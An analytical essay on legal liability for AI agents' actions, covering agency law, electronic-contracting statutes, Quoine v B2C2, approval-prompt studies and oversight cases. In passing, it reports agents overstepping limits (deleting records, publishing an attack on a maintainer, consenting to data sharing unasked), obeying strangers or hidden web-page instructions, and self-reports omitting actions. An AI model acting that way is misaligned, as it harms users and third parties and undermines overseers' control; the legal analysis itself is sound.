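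Yao turns the developer's side of this into a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- **Verification gates.** Before any high-risk action, the AI agent describes what it will do and obtains confirmation.
- **Epistemic transparency.** When it makes a recommendation, the product shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Runtime grounding.** During a long task, it checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
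- **Forensic logging.** Whoever controls the logs keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

Yao lists external evaluators as a way to meet the third requirement but not the first, under which someone, apparently the user, must give an "affirmative confirmation". If so, an evaluator's pass would show that the developer took some care, but the user would still have to confirm an irreversible deletion. A user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear more of the blame, provided the warning was specific and in proportion to the risk. Permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing a defamatory claim about a stranger. If logs are missing or selective, a court could hold that against whoever controlled them.

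The second question may be harder to answer than Yao suggests. The AI agent itself writes the sub-goals in a log, and a fluent model can describe almost any step as a means to the user's goal. Lawyers on both sides would argue about whether the description made sense. Yao has not tested the scheme against court decisions, and acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them.

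### Does the user's liability fall away?

Yao's boldest claim is that the user's vicarious liability "detaches entirely" when the AI agent drifts. Twenty years earlier, in her account of the Restatement, DeMott had rejected the analogy between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic. Under §7.07, the employer escapes liability because the employee was serving a private purpose, but a program has no private purpose and is running because the user started it.

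The victim of a frolic can also still sue the driver, and that threat gives drivers a reason to behave. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. If the user isn't liable, the client can only sue the developer, a company it has no contract with and whose product it may never have seen.

Strict product liability is supposed to fill that gap, but it may be less strict than it sounds. A claimant could argue that a product was defective because it required no human approval for high-stakes actions, according to *Agentic AI Part II*, an overview by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Courts would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer had properly considered the risks. Those questions resemble a negligence inquiry, and the client would need expensive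 experts to answer them.

The firm uses an AI agent because it costs less than paying an employee, and it keeps the savings when things go well. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through others without letting them escape the consequences of their choices. If a human employee had carelessly deleted the bookings, the firm would be liable. It would be odd if the client's claim became weaker because the firm had replaced that employee with software.

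Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that many legal rules depend on what a defendant meant to do, but AI programs have no intentions. They would therefore apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the programs, and presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In their view, using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Desai and Riedl dislike the language of presumed intentions because it encourages readers to credit software with human abilities, but they accept that the real question is who should answer for the software's use.

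The contractor analogy has a similar problem, which matters more because the analogy covers far more cases than drift does. Under §7.07(3), a worker is an employee if the principal "controls or has the right to control" how the work is done, even if the principal never uses that right. The firm could have required a prompt before every deletion, watched the AI agent work or stopped it halfway. Few people who hire a builder can do that. On this test the AI agent looks more like an employee than a contractor, and that comparison would make the firm liable.

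Yao's position is more moderate in practice than its slogan suggests. The main example of drift is a companion chatbot that steers a vulnerable user towards self-harm. The user is the victim, so had no liability to remove. In another case, a coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Yao holds that the operator may still be liable, depending on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. A deployer, such as the firm, can also be liable for giving an AI agent too much freedom.

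There is a good case for sparing someone like Heyneman from liability, who had little way to foresee a sponsorship deal. The case is weaker for a business that grants access to other people's records. Drift is good evidence that the product was badly designed, which is a reason to let the firm recover money from the developer. It is a much weaker reason to deny the client a claim against the firm.

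### The developer's hidden share of control

The right to control is also less complete than the firm may think. The product maker designs the prompts, and the model developer's training affects what the AI agent will try. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals". Their influence is persistent, extensive and hard to see, even while the AI agent supposedly acts for the user alone. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the phrase a few months earlier for developers, platforms and advertisers.

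Agency law has no category for such a party. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises Lee's argument that courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on developers that would protect users and outsiders. Lee would adapt agency law rather than abandon it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* notes that whether an AI agent pauses for approval is a design choice that the developer, deployer or user may make. An approval record marked "autonomous" may therefore reflect either the employee's decision or the default setting.

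Cheong and colleagues go further and doubt that AI agents can meet the duties that a legal agent owes a principal: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite tests in which AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive data after a stranger called the request urgent. In one case an AI agent recognised that it should consult its owner before obeying a stranger's request about files, but obeyed anyway. This is a strong reason not to treat AI agents as legal agents. But those duties protect the principal, so the AI agent's failure to serve the firm well doesn't explain why the client should bear the loss.

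In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats these as versions of old problems about information, authority and loyalty. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, and asks when and how often the agent must come back for consent. Principals normally manage such problems with incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

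Desai and Riedl are more hopeful about monitoring. Developers can build software that has to report what it does, and an online shop's own systems can refuse an AI agent's order. The second safeguard seems more reliable, because an AI agent's report on itself can leave out some of its actions.

One American court has treated a software company as a legal agent, though for a narrower purpose. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Federal discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated to Workday a traditional part of hiring, the rejection of candidates. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily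 allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

*Mobley v. Workday* is consistent with the Restatement, because the alleged legal agent is the company and not its program. The reasoning depends on how much of the hiring decision employers handed over to Workday. If recruiters had genuinely decided on each application themselves, Workday would have looked more like the seller of a tool. Mobley had no approval log to show that they hadn't, but one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no recruiter had reviewed his application.

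## Contracts made by software without human review

A contract normally requires two parties to agree. When one company's AI agent places an order and another company's computer accepts it, no person has agreed to that order, and possibly nobody knows about it until the goods arrive. American lawyers faced this problem in the late 1990s, when the software mostly reordered parts as stock ran low. They decided that such orders should bind the people who use the software.

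### The American rule

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for state legislatures to enact. According to the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have enacted it, while New York has its own statute. Under UETA, courts cannot reject a contract just because it is electronic. They still apply ordinary contract law to decide whether the parties reached a deal and on what terms.

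Section 2 defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". The name is misleading because the drafters' comments treat the program as a tool, not a legal agent. In an *automated transaction*, at least one side's system acts without review by an individual in the ordinary course. If a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer accepts, both sides are automated. If an employee of the supplier reviews each order, only the carmaker's side is automated, but the statute still covers the deal.

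Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats both rules almost word for word. Nobody intended the particular deal, but the drafters answered that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

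Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. They give three examples of purchase orders attributable to the buyer: one typed by the buyer, one typed by an authorised employee, and one issued by the buyer's computer when stock falls below a set level. Under this rule, an order binds the buyer equally whether a person confirmed it, an evaluator passed it or nobody saw it.

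The federal E-SIGN Act, which Congress added in 2000, also protects contracts made by electronic agents, but only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", a phrase Congress didn't define. An unsigned article by TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents for the web, points out that the Senate's report on an earlier version of the bill left attribution to existing judge-made law. This hardly mattered for 25 years because the software did what someone had told it to do.

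### What a confirmation screen changes

A contract can form without confirmation, but under section 10 the lack of a confirmation step can let someone cancel it. Suppose a buyer who wants 100 widgets types 1,000 into a seller's website. If the site gave the buyer no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, the buyer can undo the order. To do so, the buyer must tell the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

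The buyer loses this special right if a screen shows the order and asks them to confirm it, and is left with the general law on mistakes. The drafters wanted to give sellers a reason to build such screens. The rule depends on whether the buyer had a chance to catch the error, so the right is lost even if they clicked without reading the screen.

Section 10 also covers parties who agree on a procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows it, the other doesn't, and the procedure would have caught the error, the party who complied can withdraw from the erroneous order. For example, two companies could agree that an employee of the buyer will approve every order above $10,000. If the buyer skips that approval and its AI agent orders ten times too much, the seller can probably withdraw from the order, but the buyer can't use this rule to do so.

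Interpretations differ on how far section 10 helps people who shop through AI agents. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says individuals may be able to avoid purchases their AI agents made if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The drafters' comment reads the right more narrowly, as covering only errors that an individual makes while dealing with the other side's program. Under that comment, an error by a program is a "system error", which the parties must resolve through an agreed procedure or the law of mistake.

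The narrower reading fits the text better, but it has an odd result. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for "two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and whose AI tool orders 101 two-packs. A shopper who made that mistake personally, on a site with no confirmation screen, could undo the order, but the user of the AI tool probably couldn't. A confirmation screen might not help the user either, since it could be shown only to the AI agent, which would click through it. A user who mistypes an instruction to the shop's own AI assistant is closer to the shopper's position, because that assistant is plainly another party's electronic agent.

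### Malfunction and hijacking

According to TinyFish, a preliminary working-group memorandum warned UETA's drafters that attribution could be too strict. It argued for treating an electronic agent's operations as the user's acts, but with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The worry was reasonable, because a person who starts a program accepts some risk but has hardly chosen to buy whatever a criminal makes the program order.

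The final text contains no such list, but the comments make it less strict than it looks. Under them, a person can rebut attribution with evidence of fraud or forgery, and security procedures are expected to help courts decide whether a hacker intervened. If a thief steals the buyer's password and places an order, the order isn't the buyer's act. If a malfunction causes the order, it is still the buyer's act, though the buyer can try to rely on the law of mistake.

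AI agents make hijacking harder to classify. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, which the agent reads and follows. The resulting order comes from the user's own account and software, without a stolen password or forged message. UETA doesn't settle whose act this is, so a court could attribute it to the user, whose tool placed the order, or to the attacker, who chose it.

Broad defences would also be unfair to sellers. A seller can't inspect the buyer's software, and every buyer who regretted a purchase would have a reason to blame a malfunction. In TinyFish's summary, Ayres and Balkin argue that contract law is based on what people outwardly communicate, so someone who deploys an AI agent to make contracts cannot avoid those contracts by pleading ignorance of what it did.

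### Uganda's opportunity to review

Some legislatures gave human review a larger role. Under section 13 of Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act, 2011*, a party that uses an electronic agent is bound whether or not it reviewed the agent's actions or the terms. But a party that *interacts* with an electronic agent is bound only if a person representing it could have reviewed the terms before the contract formed. A buyer is therefore not bound if their only contact with the seller was a program that never displayed the terms. As under UETA's section 10, an opportunity is enough, so a buyer who scrolls past the terms is bound.

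Consumers get more protection. The seller must let them review the whole transaction, correct mistakes and withdraw before they place an order. If it doesn't, they can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving the goods or services. A separate rule gives them seven days to cancel even if the seller met these requirements.

Uganda also adopted a malfunction defence like the one the 1999 memorandum called for. A message from an automatic system is attributed to the person who programmed the system, or had it programmed, unless someone proves that the system "did not execute the programming properly". This test works for a stock-control program with a bug. It is much less clear how to apply it to a language model, which may carry out every calculation correctly and still order the wrong thing. Nobody wrote the step that went wrong, so there is no instruction to compare it with.

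Another provision of the Ugandan text, on errors by the electronic agent itself, is confusingly drafted. It lists steps much like those a buyer must take under UETA to escape a mistaken order, such as giving notice and returning the goods, but presents them as conditions for the contract to exist. Read literally, the provision would create a contract only after someone had returned the goods.

### The UNCITRAL model law

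The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) returned to the subject in July 2024, when it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law takes effect only in countries that enact it, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which may produce different outputs from the same input, as language models often do.

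Article 5 prevents courts from denying effect to a contract solely because no person reviewed it. The guide explains that the Commission wanted to avoid separate bodies of contract law for deals with and without human involvement. This comes close to directly rejecting human approval as a test of a contract's validity. The parties may still adopt such a test themselves, because a contract can, according to the guide, require a human to carry out a particular step.

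Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to carry it out. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not prevent attribution. UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, so attributing an order to the buyer does not by itself decide what the buyer owes.

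Article 8, which countries may leave out, offers a way to escape. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

1. The party who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The guide applies this to programming errors, outside interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising output. It covers most of what the 1999 memorandum was meant to protect, but only where the other side had reason to notice that something was wrong. That seems a fair compromise, since an honest seller who noticed nothing keeps the deal. However, the parties can agree to exclude article 8, and a large platform would probably do so in its standard terms.

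Article 10 of the model law prevents a party from avoiding the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract. If the firm promised the client to keep its booking records safe, it could not defend itself by saying that the AI agent deleted them, whether or not anyone clicked "approve". The client would still have to show what the firm had promised.

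UNCITRAL's model law does not deal with companies that supply the AI system to the user. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. Like the model law, these rules start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but they also address the consumer's relationship with the assistant's supplier. That relationship matters because consumers usually have little say in how the assistant works.

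### Trades at 250 times the market price

All these rules leave some questions to the law of mistake, which often depends on what the other party knew. In 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a computer program's owner "knew".

B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine stopped outside prices from reaching the exchange. B2C2's program then could not find enough orders to calculate a price, so it used the price its programmer had set for such an event, which was ten bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Meanwhile, Quoine's system was closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it automatically bought ether for them at B2C2's price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the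 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Four of the five judges rejected this. Since a program has no knowledge of its own, they looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price and had meant to exploit that, and found that he had not. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not the terms of the trades.

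Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he would have allowed the reversal because such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, which is valuable in a market where thousands of later deals may depend on an earlier one. The dissent's approach is harder to apply to less extreme prices, because a price three times too high might result from a mistake or from a panic.

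The majority's test suited B2C2's software, which quoted ten bitcoin because a person had typed that number into it. TinyFish notes that the court made clear its reasoning was for deterministic programs. A language model can take steps that no programmer specified. TinyFish describes a controlled study in which researchers told an AI agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also consented to the sharing of the user's data for personalised advertising, without asking anyone, because it had concluded that this step was required. No programmer had written that decision, and the user did not know about it.

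If courts applied the majority's test to AI agents, they would nearly always find that the programmer knew nothing about the deal. The owner of an AI agent could then keep almost any windfall, even if the agent's own log contained the words "the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point". It is also unclear whose knowledge should count. Proskauer notes that UETA's comment about "programing and use" seems to assume the same intention behind both. But an AI agent's developer and its user are different parties, and the developer may have built the agent to favour shops that pay the developer.

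Lord Mance's test avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the deal, so his dissent looks like the better starting point for software whose actions aren't fixed in advance. His test is also closer to article 8, under which it is enough that the other party should have known. UNCITRAL's working group considered a general rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges.

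### The sponsorship at Davos

The 24,000-franc sponsorship that Sebastian Heyneman's AI agent agreed to overnight shows how these rules differ in practice. Suppose an employee of the organiser had negotiated with the agent by email and believed the deal was genuine. Swiss law might well govern a real dispute, so what follows compares the rules and does not predict the outcome.

Under UETA, the emails would be Heyneman's and could form a contract even though he was asleep. The special right in section 10 wouldn't help him, because he made no error in dealing with the organiser's software. He would have to rely on the law of mistake, and would probably have to show that the organiser had reason to know of the mistake. The organiser could reply that someone who leaves an AI agent to negotiate overnight accepts the risk of what it agrees to.

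Uganda's statute would bind Heyneman as the party using the electronic agent. Its protection for people who could not review the terms would go to the organiser, who was interacting with a program. Heyneman could try to prove that the system had not executed its programming properly, though that would be difficult. His best option might be the seven-day right to cancel, if a court accepted a sponsor as a consumer.

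In a country that had enacted article 8, he would have a good argument on the first condition. A person who asks for meetings does not usually expect to become a corporate sponsor, although sponsorship is a common way to get into such events. The second condition is harder to meet, because an employee who received polite emails agreeing to the normal price would have no reason for suspicion. That would change if the emails had stated that an AI agent was writing them and that its user wanted only a few meetings.

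*Quoine* would add little if a human employee handled the deal for the organiser, because a court could ask what that employee knew. If the organiser had also used an AI agent, the majority would look at what that agent's programmer knew, and the programmer had probably never heard of Heyneman. Lord Mance would ask how the deal would have looked to a reasonable organiser. Even on that test, a sponsorship at the normal price would look much less like a mistake than ether at 250 times its value.

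If the AI agent had woken Heyneman and he had clicked "approve", he would have been bound under every one of these rules, much as he probably is without the click. Clicking would mainly have weakened his excuses, because he could hardly call the sponsorship unexpected after accepting it, unless the prompt had hidden the price. An evaluator's approval would not have weakened them, because he would have learned nothing from it.

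If he did owe the money, Heyneman might try to recover it from the developer. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service, and found that the terms for early products of this kind disclaimed responsibility for the product's actions and even required users to cover claims against the developer. A court might refuse to enforce a term that puts all the liability on the user if it finds the term unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided. Members of IMDA's working group liked contracts as a way to allocate these risks in advance, but expected that consumers might end up accepting most of the risks if the allocation were left to the market.

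## When human confirmation counts, and how well people check

If Sebastian Heyneman had clicked "approve", he would have lost most of his excuses, because contract law largely accepts an approval regardless of how carefully the person checked. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care needs more evidence than the approval itself. If people rarely notice a bad action when a program shows it to them, a click is poor evidence of care, and a firm that relies on clicks has a weak safeguard.

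### What 1,053 testers noticed

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode's automated check on the same commands.

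| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports that testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the automated check stopped 937 (89%). The check caught 800 that testers missed, and testers caught 6 that the check missed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

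Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. The combined figure assumes that people would behave the same way alongside an automated check. They might be less careful because they trust it, or more careful because it leaves them fewer prompts to answer.

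Repeated prompts seem to make people less likely to refuse a dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or tiredness is the natural explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they can be critical when shown something larger and less often. But a user may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

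The experiment has limits too. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment with no projects of their own at risk, and a programmer looking at their own company's database might be more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result describes the group and can't show whether a particular person usually checks well. Anthropic, which sells the product, used the results to justify a new default.

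Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from real projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The software developer Simon Willison points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the systems a business runs on. Deleting a client's booking records would probably count as such a change. The advice makes sense only if people review these changes more slowly and with better information than most of the testers did.

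### How courts tell real review from token review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company could easily evade this rule by paying someone to approve every decision without reviewing it. Europe's data protection authorities therefore advised that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

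In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have to. On this approach, the last person to sign has not necessarily made the decision. The judgment leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it.

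In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had blocked several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and it had sent the drivers standard messages without talking to them. The ruling is useful for thinking about approval records because Uber had a human step and still lost when it could not show what the reviewers had done.

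Article 22 covers decisions about people, so it would not normally apply to the deletion of a folder, and neither judgment decides who pays for an accident. An American dispute over health insurance is closer to a claim for money. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims in which the diagnosis did not match the company's list of acceptable tests and procedures. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

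Cigna sent one patient a letter, signed by a medical director, refusing to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

Patients sued Cigna over claims denied with the help of an algorithm called PxDx. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and California law lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny a claim on that ground. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, with help from PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In its view, a plan that promises a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide while the director merely "pushes the button". The court added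 that, as alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

The word "allegedly" matters because a judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. That could be a reasonable defence for simple claims, because a doctor may not need long if the only question is whether a code appears on a list.

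Two other parts of the ruling matter for AI agents. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them challenge the review process. Proof that nobody really reviewed a decision does not prove that the decision was wrong. Who could challenge PxDx also depended partly on Cigna's records. Three of the six patients could not, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims, and they had no evidence for their suspicion that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx.

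The case is still far from a verdict. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another patient, leaving two. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for arguments in favor of a class action, which would let the patients sue on behalf of others. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

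### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. In her account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin does not treat the driver's distraction as purely a personal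 failing, because attention fades when people passively watch a system that nearly always works. The testers' decline over a session fits this pattern.

The driver was still at fault for watching television. But the company that designed the job deserves a share of the blame, because it could have foreseen that someone doing that job would stop paying attention. Htin goes further, arguing that a regulator who requires people to do something they cannot reliably do is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

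Approval prompts can easily turn an employee into a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for failures they had little control over. The product maker designs the prompt and the firm decides how many the employee must answer, but only the employee's name appears beside the approval. If the law treated every click as an acceptance of responsibility, product makers would have a reason to add prompts that prevent few accidents but shift the blame to someone else.

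The client whose records disappeared would not necessarily suffer from this, because the firm is liable for its employee's carelessness. But the employee might lose their job, and the click could weaken the firm's claim against the product maker. A private user has more to lose because they have no employer to pay for them.

People who approve an AI system's recommendations are aware of the risk. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports that every physician interviewed worried about relying too heavily on AI. One also worried that documenting whether they accepted or rejected its advice could affect their liability.

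### How mock jurors judge the person who decides

Whether that physician is right to worry depends partly on how jurors react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI system's advice harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* with 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

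The patient in the story had ovarian cancer, and the AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI system's advice | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
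| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.

The American adults rated the doctor's decision 0.42 points higher when it agreed with the AI system's advice, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Agreement mattered even more to German physicians when the dose was nonstandard, and they rated that decision 0.76 points higher if the AI system had recommended it. German adults rated a nonstandard dose about the same whether or not the AI system had recommended it. All three groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who overruled advice to give the standard dose.

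So a doctor is usually safest agreeing with the AI system, especially when it recommends standard care. This makes acceptance weaker evidence of independent judgement, because someone who only wants to avoid blame would also accept. The effect is small, though, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale. The participants judged only one medical story, in 2023 and 2024, and did not deliberate as a real jury would. An office employee who approves a deletion also has no equivalent of a standard dose to follow.

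In a more recent experiment, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. In one case, much like that of the deleted bookings, an AI system deleted important business data from a shared server without asking anyone. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company supplying the AI system and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

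About 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks blamed the AI system in at least one case. One of them first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. In the second round, when the company's AI system could no longer be blamed, this participant assigned 25% to the victim, 45% to the user and only 30% to the company.

How common this is depends on how it is measured. If the company should inherit all of its system's blame, some of that blame shifted to the victim or the user in 73% of the relevant answers. But this measure also counts a shift when a participant might simply have increased everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift in 27% of the answers. This gives some support to Elish's idea, and suggests that victims can take on some of the blame too. It also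 suggests that users may be blamed even if they never clicked "approve".

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would change their findings once they learned how those findings affected compensation. Under some American rules, for instance, a victim who is 50% at fault receives nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold after participants learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that was not told. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. If a law made compensation depend on whether a confirmation was genuine, most jurors would probably not change their findings to help the victim, but a few might.

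### When a click is good evidence of care

Five things help show whether a person confirmed an action with care: how long they took, what information was on the screen, how competent they were, what power they had to refuse, and how many prompts they had to answer. In the first version of the deleted-records example, the employee saw "Delete folder 'bookings' (2,114 files)?" and clicked "approve".

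The log records when the employee clicked but not when the question appeared, so nobody can calculate how long the employee had to think. Adding that time would be easy. Hundreds of quick answers in a row would be hard to defend, though a single one would prove little.

The prompt showed the folder's name and size, but not that the client still used the records, that no other copy existed or that the deletion was permanent. An employee who read every word could still have made the wrong choice. That would be a reason to blame the product maker, which decided what the prompt would show, or the firm, if it had never recorded in the product which folders belonged to clients.

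Competence depends mainly on whom the firm asked. Someone who dealt with the client every week would probably recognise the bookings, while a temporary worker in their first week might not. The firm should be able to explain why it chose this person, which Uber could not do for its reviewers.

The employee also needed a real chance to say no. Clicking "reject" must stop the deletion, and must not get the employee into trouble for working slowly. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A firm that measures its staff this way can hardly expect them to stop and investigate. Htin suggests deliberately slowing people down, for example by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. A storage product could similarly require the employee to name the client whose records would be deleted.

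The number of prompts the employee had already answered that day may matter most. The employee's confirmation was a plausible safeguard if this was the day's only prompt, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that people answering their sixtieth prompt of the morning catch about one dangerous command in twenty. Since August 2026, it has been harder for a firm to claim that it could not have known this.

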